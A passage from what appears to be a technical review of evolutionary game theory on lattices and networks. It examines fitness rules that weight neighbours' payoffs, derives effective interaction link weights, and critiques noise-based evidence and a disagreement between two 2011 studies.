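| Larger of P and P̄ | v = 0.5 | cooperators die out at T = 1.42 |
| Mean of P and P̄ | u = 0.5, or v = 0 | cooperators die out at T = 1.82 |
| Mostly P̄ | u above 0.8 | defectors die out even at T = 2 |

The last row comes from simulations in which all players updated at once, while the other rows come from simulations in which they updated one at a time, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The order is still consistent with both studies.

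Sun, de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and resource allocation*, used the rule of Jin and colleagues in a more elaborate model. Half the players lose a fixed amount when they cooperate with a defector, as in a strict prisoner's dilemma, and the other half gain that amount, as in the snowdrift game. Players also hold resources. The more a player has, the more likely its neighbours are to copy it, and each time a neighbour does, it passes 10 per cent of its own resources to that player.

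When the researchers set the fixed amount to zero, so that everyone played the simplified lattice game, cooperators made up only about 30 per cent of players at u = 0, even for very small temptations. At u = 1 they still dominated at T = 1.4. In the mixed population, a smaller weight of 0.2 increased the share of cooperators at a given T, but cooperation still vanished at about T = 1.225, as it did at zero weight. Moving resources raised that limit to about 1.325 for both weights. Sun and colleagues credit both mechanisms with raising the limit, but at this weight their figures support the claim only for the resources.

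### Which neighbours count, and how much

Other models replace the neighbours' average payoff with a different summary of their payoffs. In *Evaluating fitness by integrating the highest payoff within the neighborhood promotes cooperation*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2012) mixed a player's own payoff with the highest payoff in its neighbourhood, and called the weight on the highest payoff the "trust level". Any trust level above zero produced more cooperation than accumulated payoff alone, and the snowdrift game showed a similar benefit. Cooperation also increased when trust levels varied from player to player. The highest earner nearby may well be a defector, in which case the defector's payoff raises the fitness of a cooperator it exploits.

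Hu, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating the information from direct and indirect neighbors into fitness evaluation*, calculated fitness from a player's own payoff, the average payoff of its direct neighbours and the average payoff of its indirect neighbours, with a separate weight for each average. Both averages helped cooperation, but the direct neighbours had the greater influence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Does coveting the performance of neighbors of thy neighbor enhance spatial reciprocity?*, added information about the neighbourhood to the Fermi rule itself, which also strongly promoted cooperation.

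Jin, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous fitness promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, replaced the neighbours' average payoff P̄ with a weighted average, arguing that some neighbours affect a player more than others do. Two parameters set the weights, and moderate values of both favoured cooperation.

*Effective utility-driven spatial segregation and its impact on cooperation evolution* (Wang, Sun and Chen, 2025) gives each player its own weight between 0 and 1, which it can copy from a neighbour just as it copies a strategy. The weight applies to the partner's payoff from the game the two have just played. Unlike P̄, this payoff excludes what the partner earns from its other neighbours.

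Players on this lattice had eight neighbours, with K = 0.1 and rare random changes in both strategies and weights. Nearly everyone cooperated up to about T = 1.6. Cooperation dropped sharply around 1.8, but even above T = 8, about 58 per cent of players cooperated. A likely explanation is that raising T can increase a selfless cooperator's score as much as a selfish defector's. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets 0. If the defector cares only about its own payoff and the cooperator only about its partner's, both score T from that game.

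Players with similar weights also formed clusters, and players at the borders between clusters cooperated less than those inside. The clustering was strongest near T = 1.8, where cooperation was falling fastest.

### Payoffs from a second network

Several models add a second network and let scores depend on what happens there. The simplest version has two square lattices, and each player has a counterpart in the same position on the other lattice. Players play and copy only on their own lattice, so the lattices affect each other only through scores.

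Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Evolution of public cooperation on interdependent networks*, gave counterparts on the two lattices the same score, a mixture of their payoffs from the public goods game. In the most uneven mixture, the payoff on lattice B made up 99 per cent of the score, and lattice B behaved almost like an isolated lattice. With a return of 0.76, just above the minimum at which cooperators can survive, lattice B settled with many defectors and a few clusters of cooperators, while cooperators took over lattice A completely, though this took about ten times as long. Lattice A's advantage shrank as the mixture became more even, and with equal shares both lattices behaved almost like isolated ones.

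Wang and colleagues explain this result by how fast each strategy spreads. A defector on lattice A that exploits its neighbours barely raises its own score, so defection spreads slowly there. Clusters of cooperators grow slowly in any case, so the delay harms them less. Players in this model borrow no payoffs from their own neighbours, so cooperation can gain simply because a player's own earnings count for less. A high u in the weighted rule also reduces the weight of those earnings.

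In Wang and colleagues' 2013 model, a player's score is a weighted average of its own payoff, the average payoff of its neighbours, and the average payoff of its counterpart's neighbours. When they raised the weight on each of the two neighbour averages from 0 to 0.45, leaving 0.1 on the player's own payoff, the return that cooperators need to survive fell from 0.748 to 0.33. The return at which cooperators take over fell from 1.09 to 0.35, so they won even when a contributor got back little more than a third of what it had put in.

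Raising both weights together cannot separate the effects of the two averages, so the simulations also varied each weight on its own. The average payoff of a player's own neighbours helped whatever the other weight was. The average from the second lattice helped much less unless the weight on the neighbours' average was already substantial.

The second lattice helps only if clusters of cooperators form in matching places on both. Wang and colleagues tested this by starting a simulation with one circular block of cooperators in the same place on both lattices and two others on one lattice only. With a return of 0.66, only the matching block survived, and it then spread. In another test, with a return of 0.7, they kept shuffling the strategies on only one lattice so that no clusters could form there, and cooperators died out on both lattices.

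In Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2013), *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation*, only some players could add a share of the payoff of their counterpart on the other lattice to their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was highest when about half the players received this extra payoff and the share was large. These players had higher total payoffs than their neighbours, who copied them, much as ordinary players copy a hub on a scale-free network. The gain disappeared when players with the extra payoff were made much less likely to pass on their strategies. Cooperation also gained little when the extra payoff flowed in only one direction. This model adds inequality because the extra payoff comes on top of a player's own, whereas the weighted rule shifts a fixed total weight from one payoff to another.

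Ma analysed two-layer networks mathematically, under weak selection, in *Optimal bias of utility function between two-layer network* (2024). Players in each layer play the donation game, and their scores combine their own payoff with the payoffs of associated players in the other layer. On some, but not all, of the random networks with 25 players in each layer, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation was lowest when the weight on a player's own payoff approached zero. That minimum was well below the ratio for a single layer.

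## Who affects whom when neighbours' payoffs count

Both 2011 studies that brought in the neighbours' average explained part of their results by a change in who affects whom, although the lattice itself stays the same in both models. Wang, Du and colleagues concluded that raising u alters the "effective interaction network". Wang, Murks and colleagues suggested that counting the neighbours' payoffs might connect "previously unrelated individuals". Both papers cite *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) for a similar effect, in which two players who are not neighbours on a lattice can still belong to the same public goods group, so a contribution by one raises the payoff of the other.

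All three papers inferred the new links from the way cooperation responds to noise. None of them worked out which players these links connect or how strong they are, though for the weighted rule this takes only a little algebra. Let the weight of the link from player j to player i be the change in i's fitness when j switches from defecting to cooperating and everyone else stays the same. The effective interaction network consists of all links with nonzero weight, including each player's link to itself.

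### The fitness of one player, term by term

Take the donation game on a network where everyone has k neighbours, and write s = 1 for a cooperator and s = 0 for a defector. If n of player i's neighbours cooperate, its accumulated payoff is

P = −ck·s + b·n.

The neighbourhood average payoff P̄ is the mean of this expression over i's k neighbours. Each cooperating neighbour loses ck in total, which lowers the average by c. If i cooperates, each of its neighbours receives b from it, which raises the average by b.

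The other benefits that reach the neighbours come from players two steps away. Let m be the number of two-step routes that start at i and end at a cooperator other than i. A second-order neighbour who shares two neighbours with i lies at the end of two such routes and counts twice. Each route adds b to one neighbour's payoff, and so b/k to the average:

P̄ = b·s − c·n + (b/k)·m.

Mixing the two payoffs with weights 1 − u and u and collecting terms gives

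f = [ub − (1 − u)ck]·s + [(1 − u)b − uc]·n + (ub/k)·m.

The first bracket is the weight of a player's link to itself, and the second is the weight of its link from each neighbour. The last term links the player to each second-order neighbour, with weight ub/k times the number of neighbours the two share.

On the square lattice, a player has four neighbours and eight second-order neighbours. It shares two neighbours with each of the four players diagonally next to it, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. With b = 3 and c = 1, the weights are:

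| Who cooperates | How many | u = 0 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player itself | 1 | −4 | −0.5 | 3 |
| A direct neighbour | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| A player diagonally next to it | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A player two steps straight away | 4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Everyone | 13 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row is a check. If everyone cooperates, each player earns 4 × (3 − 1) = 8 and its neighbours earn the same, so any weighted average of the two payoffs must also be 8. At u = 0.5 the sum is −0.5 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.375 = 8. The total is k(b − c) at every u, so changing u only redistributes a fixed amount of influence among the players.

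Direct neighbours have less influence as u rises, and above u = b/(b + c), here 0.75, a cooperating neighbour lowers a player's fitness. The benefit b it gives enters through the player's own payoff, which by then has little weight, while the cost it pays enters through the neighbours' average payoff.

### Credit for one's own gifts

A player's link to itself changes most, rising from −4 at u = 0 to −0.5 at u = 0.5. Of this 3.5 increase, 2 comes from the lower weight on the player's own costs. The other 1.5 arises because cooperating raises the neighbours' average payoff by 3, and half of that now counts towards the player's fitness.

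The weight of a player's link to itself becomes positive when u exceeds ck/(b + ck), which is 4/7, or about 0.57, in the example. Above that value, a player would raise its own score by cooperating. But players in these models compare their score with a neighbour's rather than choosing the strategy that raises their own, and a cooperator's gifts also raise the neighbour's score. At u = 0.5, a lone cooperator among defectors scores −0.5, while each defector beside it scores 1. The cooperator scores higher only when its link to itself outweighs its link to a neighbour, which happens here when u is above 7/11, or about 0.64.

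*The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki, 2023) models a related effect as a loop that joins a player to itself. A loop on the network of games helps cooperation because a cooperator collects part of the benefit it produces, while a loop on the network of learning hinders cooperation because it makes a player reluctant to change its strategy. The weighted rule adds a loop only on the network of games.

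Credit for gifts can also occur without any new links to other players. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, gave each player a utility that combines its own income with its partners' income from the same games, with weights 1 − Q and Q. What the partners earn from anyone else does not count. In the donation game with k neighbours, this utility is

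k[Qb − (1 − Q)c]·s + [(1 − Q)b − Qc]·n.

With b = 3, c = 1, Q = 0.5 and four neighbours, a player's own cooperation adds 4 to its utility under Szabó and Szolnoki's rule, but lowers it by 0.5 under the weighted rule at u = 0.5. Each neighbour's cooperation adds 1 under both rules. The difference arises because Szabó and Szolnoki add up the partners' incomes, while P̄ averages the neighbours' payoffs and so includes only a quarter of what the player gives them.

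Because this utility doesn't involve outsiders, Szabó and Szolnoki could replace their model with an ordinary game between selfish players. They kept the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and changed only the payoffs when one player cooperates and the other defects. At Q = 0.5, the cooperator and the defector get the same amount. Their players also consider switching strategy independently instead of copying a neighbour, so cooperating is attractive if it raises their own utility.

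With copying, credit for gifts does little to help cooperators if everyone is linked to everyone else. Suppose all N players are neighbours, and a defector earns D more than a cooperator. Each player's neighbour average excludes their own payoff, so the cooperator's neighbour average is higher than the defector's by D/(N − 1). The defector still has higher fitness unless u exceeds (N − 1)/N, whatever the values of b and c. With 101 players, this threshold is about 0.99.

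*Public goods games on any population structure* reports a parallel result. A contributor gets back a share of its own multiplied contribution, so contributing raises its own payoff once the multiplication factor exceeds the group size. Even then, cooperation fails on a fully connected network, because defectors always earn more than the cooperators who might copy them.

### Links to second-order neighbours

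How much the new links help depends on a player's position. Suppose a straight front separates cooperators from defectors on the square lattice, again with b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0.5. A cooperator at the front has three cooperating neighbours, two cooperators diagonal to it and three cooperators two steps away in a straight line. Its fitness is −0.5 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.125 = 5.125. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour, two cooperators diagonal to it and one cooperator two steps away in a straight line, so its fitness is 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 = 2.875. The cooperator leads by 2.25, of which 0.75 comes from second-order neighbours. At u = 0 it would lead by 2.

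If the defector now copies the cooperator, the new cooperator sticks out from the front, with defectors on three sides. It has as many cooperators among its second-order neighbours as the defector beside it, so the new links cancel out. The defector leads by 1.5, down from 7 at u = 0, entirely because the links to oneself and to direct neighbours have changed.

Wu and Yang (2014), in *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors*, pointed to the same links in a model where each player gives a fraction α of its payoff to its neighbours in equal shares. If everyone has k neighbours, this is the weighted rule with α in place of u. They note that a player's gains depend on the strategies of its neighbours' neighbours, so changing the payoffs of the two-player game cannot reproduce the model.

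They simulated donation-type payoffs on a lattice of 256 × 256 players, who copied only neighbours with higher scores. Without sharing, cooperators died out when the benefit fell to about 11 times the cost. At α = 0.4 they survived until the benefit fell to about 3.2 times the cost, and above α = 0.7 they took over even when it was twice the cost. For comparison, at that last ratio the expansion gives a lone defector lower fitness than its neighbours once u exceeds 2/3.

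Wu and Yang also found that at α = 0.5 and intermediate costs, cooperators did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the snowdrift game, the reverse of the usual order. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators form compact blocks, and a player inside a block has cooperators as neighbours and as neighbours' neighbours. Sharing therefore benefits it more than a player in one of the thin filaments that cooperators form in the snowdrift game.

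The same counting applies to public goods groups, where Szolnoki and colleagues first described such links. On the square lattice, a player shares two groups of five with each direct neighbour, two with each diagonal player and one with each player two steps away in a straight line. If every contribution returns 0.6 to each member, the links from these players have weights of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The player belongs to five groups, so its own cooperation changes its payoff by 5 × 0.6 − 5 = −2. The public goods game therefore links each player to the same twelve others as the weighted rule, even though its players count only their own payoffs. The comparison in the 2011 papers is correct about who is linked to whom, but not about the strength of the links.

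### Triangles and hubs

If two of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, the three form a triangle, and a two-step route can end at a direct neighbour. The link between the player and that neighbour then has weight (1 − u)b − uc, plus ub/k for each neighbour they share.

On a lattice where players also play with their four diagonal neighbours, k is 8. A player shares four neighbours with the player directly to its north and two with the player to its north-east. With b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0.5, the link from the northern player has a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.1875 = 1.75, and the link from the north-eastern player has a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.1875 = 1.375. The rule thus gives more influence to neighbours who share more neighbours with the player. When only a player's own payoff counts (u = 0), both weights are 3.

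If players have different numbers of neighbours, the costs their neighbours pay also affect their fitness unevenly. A neighbour pays c for each of its links, so the weight of its link to a player becomes (1 − u)b − uc × (neighbour's degree / player's degree). On the star with a hub and ten leaves, with b = 5, c = 1 and u = 0.5, the hub's cooperation changes a leaf's fitness by 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, because the leaf's fitness includes half of the 5 it receives and half of the hub's total cost of 10. Each of the other nine leaves adds 2.5 to the leaf's fitness by cooperating, although they never play with it.

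On the star, Wu and Yang's sharing rule gives very different weights from averaging, because the hub divides the payoff it shares among ten leaves. The hub's cooperation then adds 2 to a leaf's fitness, and the cooperation of each other leaf adds 0.25. Sharing also keeps the population's total payoff constant, whereas averaging counts the hub's payoff once for every leaf. The two rules agree only on networks where everyone has the same degree.

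### Lone defectors, lone cooperators and mixed regions

Wang, Du and colleagues explained their simulations by comparing one cooperator with one neighbouring defector in three local patterns on the square lattice. They used the simplified lattice game.

In one pattern, a lone cooperator stands among defectors. It earns nothing, and each of its four neighbours earns T by exploiting it. The cooperator's neighbours therefore average T, while the neighbours of one of these defectors all earn 0. The cooperator's fitness is uT and the defector's is (1 − u)T, so the defector leads by

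T(1 − 2u).

The cooperator has the higher fitness once u exceeds one half, whatever the temptation T. At T = 1.2 and u = 0.6 it leads by 0.24, and with K = 0.1 a defector that picks it copies it with probability 92 per cent. This lead comes entirely from credit for the payoffs the cooperator gives its neighbours, since there are no other cooperators around.

Another pattern is the lone defector in a lattice of cooperators. It earns 4T, and its neighbours earn 3 each and have a neighbourhood average of (4T + 12)/4 = T + 3. The defector's fitness is 4T(1 − u) + 3u and the cooperator's is 3(1 − u) + u(T + 3), which simplifies to 3 + uT. The defector leads by

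(4T − 3) + (3 − 5T)u.

At T = 1.2 this is 1.8 − 3u, which reaches zero at u = 0.6, where both players score 3.72.

Wang, Du and colleagues' expression for this pattern has 3.75 instead of 3. It would follow if the three cooperators behind the defector's neighbour earned 3 each instead of 4, which would require each of them to have a defecting neighbour. None of them has one, because there is only one defector on the lattice.

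With the printed constant of 3.75, a lone defector's lead disappears at u = 0.8 for every T, because 4T − 3 and 5T − 3.75 are 4 and 5 times T − 0.75. With 3, the lead disappears at a value of u that rises with the temptation T, from 0.6 at T = 1.2 to about 0.71 at T = 2. The paper's simulation at T = 1.2 fits the constant 3 better, since no defectors were left at u = 0.6, where the printed expression still gives a lone defector a lead of 0.45. The lead shrinks as u rises with either constant, so the error does not affect the paper's conclusion that a larger weight u weakens defectors.

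In the third pattern, cooperators and defectors mix evenly, as on a chessboard of two-by-two blocks. Every player has two neighbours of each kind, so cooperators earn 2, defectors earn 2T, and all neighbourhood averages are equal. A defector's fitness exceeds a cooperator's by 2(T − 1)(1 − u), which stays positive until u reaches 1. At T = 1.2 and K = 0.1, raising u from 0 to 0.6 lowers the probability that the cooperator copies the defector from 98 to 83 per cent. Counting the neighbours' payoffs therefore never gives cooperators the advantage in an evenly mixed region, though it slows their losses there.

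A ragged front is probably more important for the fate of clusters than any of these patterns. If only own payoff counts, a defector that turns cooperator at a straight front soon turns back, because it earns 1 and the defectors on either side of it earn 2T. But the convert's neighbours are richer, since they include a cooperator in the block behind it who earns 4. At T = 1.05 they average 2.31, compared with 1.26 for the neighbours of a defector beside it. The defector's lead is

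(1 − u)(2T − 1) − uT,

which falls from 1.1 at u = 0 to 0.24 at u = 0.4 and becomes negative just above u = 0.51. At u = 0.6 and K = 0.1, the convert copies the defector with a probability of only 13 per cent, so the front can advance one player at a time.

These patterns are snapshots and do not predict when cooperators survive. At T = 1.2 and u = 0.2, a defector still leads in every pattern, yet some clusters of cooperators persisted in the simulations.

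### Why the expansion is exact for only one of the games

In the donation game, a lone cooperator overtakes its neighbours at the same u at which a lone defector falls behind, because a player's cooperation has the same effect whatever anyone else does. In the simplified lattice game the two values are 0.5 and 0.6 at T = 1.2. Using s_i and s_j for the strategies of a player and its partner, the player's payoff from one game is

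T·s_j − (T − 1)·s_i·s_j.

The product in the second term appears because cooperating costs T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector.

According to *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016), which studies weak selection, the effects on a player's reproductive success in the donation game are a sum of separate contributions from individual players. In a general game, these effects include products of players' strategies, so they can't be fully separated into individual contributions.

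The link weights in the lattice game therefore change as strategies change. At T = 1.2 and u = 0.5, a player on the square lattice adds 0.6 to its own fitness by cooperating if all four neighbours defect, 0.35 if two of them cooperate, and 0.1 if all four cooperate. A cooperator two steps away adds 0.15 to the player's fitness through a shared neighbour that defects, and 0.125 through one that cooperates.

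The product term is small when T is close to 1. At T = 1 it is zero, so both lone players change places at u = 0.5. Fixed weights are a good approximation for the temptations at which cooperators survive in the plain model. At T = 2 the product term is as large as the payoff from mutual cooperation, so the effective interaction network is more a way of describing the model than an exact calculation.

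### Copying still follows the original links

Under the weighted rule on the square lattice, a player's fitness also depends on the four players diagonally next to it, but the player cannot copy them directly. Their strategies can reach it only through a shared neighbour.

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, placed the same players on two networks. An interaction network determines who plays with whom, and a replacement network, called the imitation network in imitation models, determines who competes to pass on a strategy to whom. The model separates playing from copying, but each player's payoff still comes only from its own games. The chessboard model of Hauert and Szabó, in which players play with their nearest neighbours and copy diagonal ones, has the same structure.

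In Ohtsuki and colleagues' analysis, cooperation did best when the network for playing the game and the network for copying strategies were identical, and selection never favoured it when the two had no links in common. They explain that similar strategies end up next to each other only through copying. If everyone has g copying links, then under weak selection a player and a neighbour on the copying network have the same strategy by descent with probability 1/(g − 1), or one third when g is 4. Cooperating with a partner from outside that network is no better than cooperating with a stranger, because the partner is as likely to defect as a random member of the population.

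Changing who copies whom can also help cooperation, even when the games stay the same. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (Zhao, Zhou and Li, 2026) used records of who met whom in an office, a high school and a village. Players played with everyone they ever met but could copy only the people they met in the current period. Cooperation needed a smaller benefit under this rule than when players could copy any of their contacts.

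The gain came from some players having many more people to copy than others. When Zhao and colleagues removed copying links evenly across a lattice, the benefit needed for cooperation did not change. In models where the networks for playing and copying change together, frequent changes can hinder cooperation.

The calculations in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* also require the imitation network to connect the whole population, because otherwise a strategy could not spread to everyone. But the network of games can be in separate pieces.

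The effective interaction network shows whose strategies enter a player's fitness, but competition extends each strategy's influence further. Suppose a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Each player then competes with its neighbours' neighbours, and a cooperator three steps away harms it by helping those rivals. This happens even when fitness is a player's own payoff.

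Under the weighted rule, players still play only with the neighbours they can copy, so the networks for playing and copying are identical. The finding of Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore does not imply that the rule harms cooperation, even though the effective interaction network reaches further than the imitation network. The rule changes the score, and one of the effective links it changes most joins each player to itself, where a cooperator is certain to meet its own strategy.

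## Noise experiments as evidence for a changed network

The link weights above follow from algebra, but the two 2011 teams reached their claim about the network by simulation. They measured the extinction threshold at different values of the noise K and compared the shape of the curve with those from other models. When players meet in pairs on a lattice without triangles, the threshold is highest at an intermediate K. Triangles usually remove this optimum, and so do public goods games in larger groups. Both teams found that counting neighbours' payoffs in fitness can also remove it, and they took this as a sign of new links between players.

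### Triangles and the best noise level

*Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) compared three lattices on which every player has four neighbours, so only the arrangement of the links differed. Players updated one at a time in the simplified lattice game. On the square lattice, where no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, the threshold peaked at a noise level of about K = 0.32 and fell towards T = 1 as K approached 0 or became very large. At a temptation just below the peak, cooperators therefore die out with either too little noise or too much.

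The kagome lattice consists of triangles joined at their corners, and each player belongs to two of them. The lattice's threshold was 1.5 at K = 0 and fell steadily as K rose, so noise only harmed cooperation.

The remaining lattice consists of groups of four players who are all linked to one another, with a single link from each player to another group. It has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but triangles in different groups share no players, and its curve was almost the same as the square lattice's. Szabó and colleagues therefore suggested that triangles help at low noise only if overlapping triangles span the whole network.

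Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki found the same contrast on random networks in *Cooperation in noisy case* (2006). On a network where each player had four neighbours and there were almost no triangles, the threshold peaked at about K = 0.37. On a network of randomly joined triangles, it fell steadily as K increased.

They explain the difference with a triangle of three cooperators surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector next to the triangle earns T. At low noise, one of these defectors, Y, soon copies its cooperating neighbour, X. Y now earns only 1 and could easily return to defecting. But X and Y share a triangle with another defector, Z, who earns 2T from them, while X now earns 3. If T is below 1.5, Z copies X when it picks X for comparison. X, Y and Z then form a new triangle of cooperators, and the process can repeat.

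Without triangles, Y and Z would have no link and could not support each other. Clusters of cooperators then need defectors to occasionally make the mistake of copying a cooperator who earns less, or they cannot grow. Too many mistakes break the clusters up, so an intermediate K is best for cooperation. Above about K = 0.4, the random network without triangles had the highest threshold of the four networks that Vukov and colleagues compared.

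| Network with four neighbours each | Triangles | Noise at which the threshold is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | none | K = 0.32 |
| Random regular network | almost none | K = 0.37 |
| Lattice of four-player groups | isolated | about the same as the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice | joined throughout | K = 0 |
| Random network of triangles | joined throughout | K near 0 |
| Chain | joined along a line | an intermediate K |

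The chain in the last row is an exception. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007), in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, linked each player on a line to the two nearest players on either side, forming overlapping triangles along the chain. The threshold still fell to 1 as K approached 0. At T = 1.03, raising K took the population from universal defection to a mixture, then to universal cooperation, and then back to universal defection. Their explanation is that spreading clusters on a line cannot avoid one another. When they added random shortcuts amounting to more than about 4 per cent of the original links, cooperators survived at some values of T above 1 even when noise was very low.

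A lattice without triangles may also lack an optimum. In preliminary runs, Szabó and colleagues found the steadily falling curve on several other lattices, including the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours, which they counted among the lattices with overlapping triangles. But if the eight neighbours are the nearest ones, every link joins the corner of a cube to the centre of a cube, so the lattice has no triangles. A missing optimum is therefore weak evidence of triangles, even in the plain model.

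### Larger groups also remove the optimum

In 2009, Szolnoki and colleagues applied the same test to the public goods game. They had players on the square lattice play in pairs or in groups of five, and measured how large the multiplication factor had to be for cooperators to survive. With pairs, the required factor was lowest at an intermediate K. At very low and very high K it rose to 2, the point at which a player in a pair gets back the full amount contributed. With groups of five, the required factor fell steadily as K approached 0.

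The result was the same when groups of four replaced pairs on the honeycomb lattice, where each player has three neighbours, and when groups of five replaced pairs on a random regular network, where each player has four. The triangular lattice, which has triangles everywhere, served as a control. There, neither pairs nor groups of seven showed an optimum, and the larger groups changed only the factor that cooperators needed.

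These simulations support the idea that groups act like triangles, but a larger group changes how much of a contribution returns to the contributor and how much each neighbour's contribution is worth, as well as who is connected to whom. The focal public goods game, in which a player's payoff comes only from the group centred on itself, allows a closer comparison. The group still has five members on the square lattice, but players two steps away no longer contribute to the payoff.

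Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, simulated this variant. They held K at 0.1 and changed the size of the contribution. All payoffs are proportional to the contribution, so contributing 0.4 at K = 0.1 is equivalent to contributing 1 at K = 0.25. On the square lattice, the optimum reappeared at the equivalent of K = 0.25, where cooperators survived with the smallest multiplication factor, about 4.3. On the triangular lattice, the required factor fell steadily as noise fell. Group size alone therefore does not remove the optimum.

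*Cooperation in regular lattices*, an earlier study by Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), allows a comparison of the two variants at almost no noise (K = 0.001). When the factor was four fifths of the group size, cooperators that became established in the full game made up about 54 per cent of players on the square lattice. In the focal game, cooperators died out whenever the factor was below the group size.

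Cooperators do better in the full game even though they lose more by contributing, relative to what a neighbour's contribution adds, so a smaller loss cannot explain this gap. At that factor, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the full game, after its own share comes back, and a neighbour's contribution raises it by 1.6. In the focal game, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. The contributions of players two steps away are the most likely reason for the gap, as Szolnoki and colleagues proposed.

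Even so, the square and kagome lattices still differ in their levels of cooperation, although they respond similarly to noise when groups are large. In the 2022 simulations at K = 0.1, the kagome lattice had more cooperators than the square lattice in the focal game, but fewer in the full game.

### Raising the weight on the neighbours' payoffs

Wang, Du and colleagues measured the threshold over a range of K at two values of the weight u. At u = 0.2, it was highest near K = 0.3, much as in the plain model. At u = 0.4, it fell steadily as K rose. They concluded that a larger u alters the interaction network by linking "essentially disconnected triplets", which are three players in a row whose end players are not linked to each other.

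The comparison with triangles has some merit. Under the weighted rule, two neighbours of the same cooperator are linked through payoffs but not through copying. The payoff link could be enough, since in the example from Vukov and colleagues, Y and Z both copy X and need their own link only for the payoffs.

But these links already exist at u = 0.2, at half the strength they have at u = 0.4, and the optimum still occurs there. The explanation therefore requires a critical strength between the two, which Wang, Du and colleagues do not estimate.

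The two 2011 teams also tested the idea on fewer networks than Szolnoki and colleagues did. Both report noise curves for the square lattice only, at two settings each, and neither used the triangular lattice as a control. Wang, Du and colleagues did simulate a random regular network, but only at K = 0.1, so they could not tell whether the optimum disappears there too.

### The two 2011 studies disagree

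Wang, Murks and colleagues used the rule with the preference parameter v. At v = 0.5, where fitness is the larger of P and P̄, the threshold was lowest at about K = 0.4 and higher on either side, making this the worst noise level for cooperation. At v = 0, where fitness is the plain mean, the threshold was instead highest at about K = 0.15. They inferred that the network had changed at v = 0.5 but not at v = 0.

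| Setting | Weight on P̄ | Updating | Threshold on the square lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0 | one at a time | highest at K = 0.32 |
| u = 0.2 | 0.2 | all at once | highest near K = 0.3 |
| u = 0.4 | 0.4 | all at once | falls steadily as K rises |
| v = 0 (same as u = 0.5) | 0.5 | one at a time | highest near K = 0.15 |
| v = 0.5 | 1 for players who earn less than their neighbours' average, 0 for those who earn more | one at a time | lowest near K = 0.4 |

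The rows for u = 0.4 and v = 0 contradict each other. If a greater weight on P̄ strengthens the links to second-order neighbours, and strong enough links remove the optimum, then the optimum should be missing at a weight of 0.5 as well as at 0.4. In the simulations, it is missing at 0.4 but present at 0.5.

The inference is also doubtful within the second study. At v = 0, second-order neighbours influence everyone's fitness. At v = 0.5, they influence only the fitness of players who earn less than their neighbours do on average. Wang, Murks and colleagues thus inferred a changed network in the case where fewer players have the extra links.

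The difference in updating could explain the contradiction. In their review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) warn that updating all players at once can give spurious results, especially as K approaches 0. The shape of the curve depends on this low-noise region, so if simultaneous updating made the threshold too high there, it could hide a peak. But Wang, Du and colleagues found a peak at u = 0.2 with the same updating, so the distortion would have to grow with u.

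The optimum may instead have moved to a lower K rather than disappeared, since mixing in an average can act like a higher K. In an evenly mixed region, the weighted rule multiplies the gap between a defector and a cooperator by 1 − u. If this factor applied everywhere, the best K would fall from 0.32 in the plain model to about 0.26 at u = 0.2, 0.19 at u = 0.4 and 0.16 at u = 0.5. The two teams found peaks close to these values, near K = 0.3 at a weight of 0.2 and near K = 0.15 at a weight of 0.5.

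This estimate is rough, because scores at the edges of clusters do not all move closer by the same factor. It suggests that the curve for u = 0.4 may peak near K = 0.2, which a scan starting above that value would miss. Wang, Du and colleagues ran their other simulations at K = 0.1, so their scan may well have gone low enough, but they do not state its range or the spacing of the values.

They also used a smaller lattice and averaged over a tenth as many time steps as the other study. The smaller lattice is unlikely to have hidden the peak, because that would require thresholds at low noise that are too high, and chance extinctions on small lattices make thresholds too low. Starting to measure too early can make thresholds too high, because cooperators who are still dying out count as survivors.

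Zhen Wang and Wen-Bo Du worked on both studies, but neither paper discusses the conflict or tests any of these explanations. No later study appears to have repeated both noise curves with the same updating and the same range of K.

### Other ways to lose the optimum

Even if a weight of 0.4 does remove the optimum, a changed network need not be the reason. Wang and Perc (2010), in *Aspiring to the fittest and promotion of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, removed it without changing how players were scored. Players still compared the payoffs they accumulated from a donation-type game with their four neighbours. The only change was that a player chose neighbour y as a potential role model with a probability proportional to exp(w × y's payoff), instead of choosing a neighbour uniformly at random. A positive w favours successful neighbours, and w = 0 is the standard rule.

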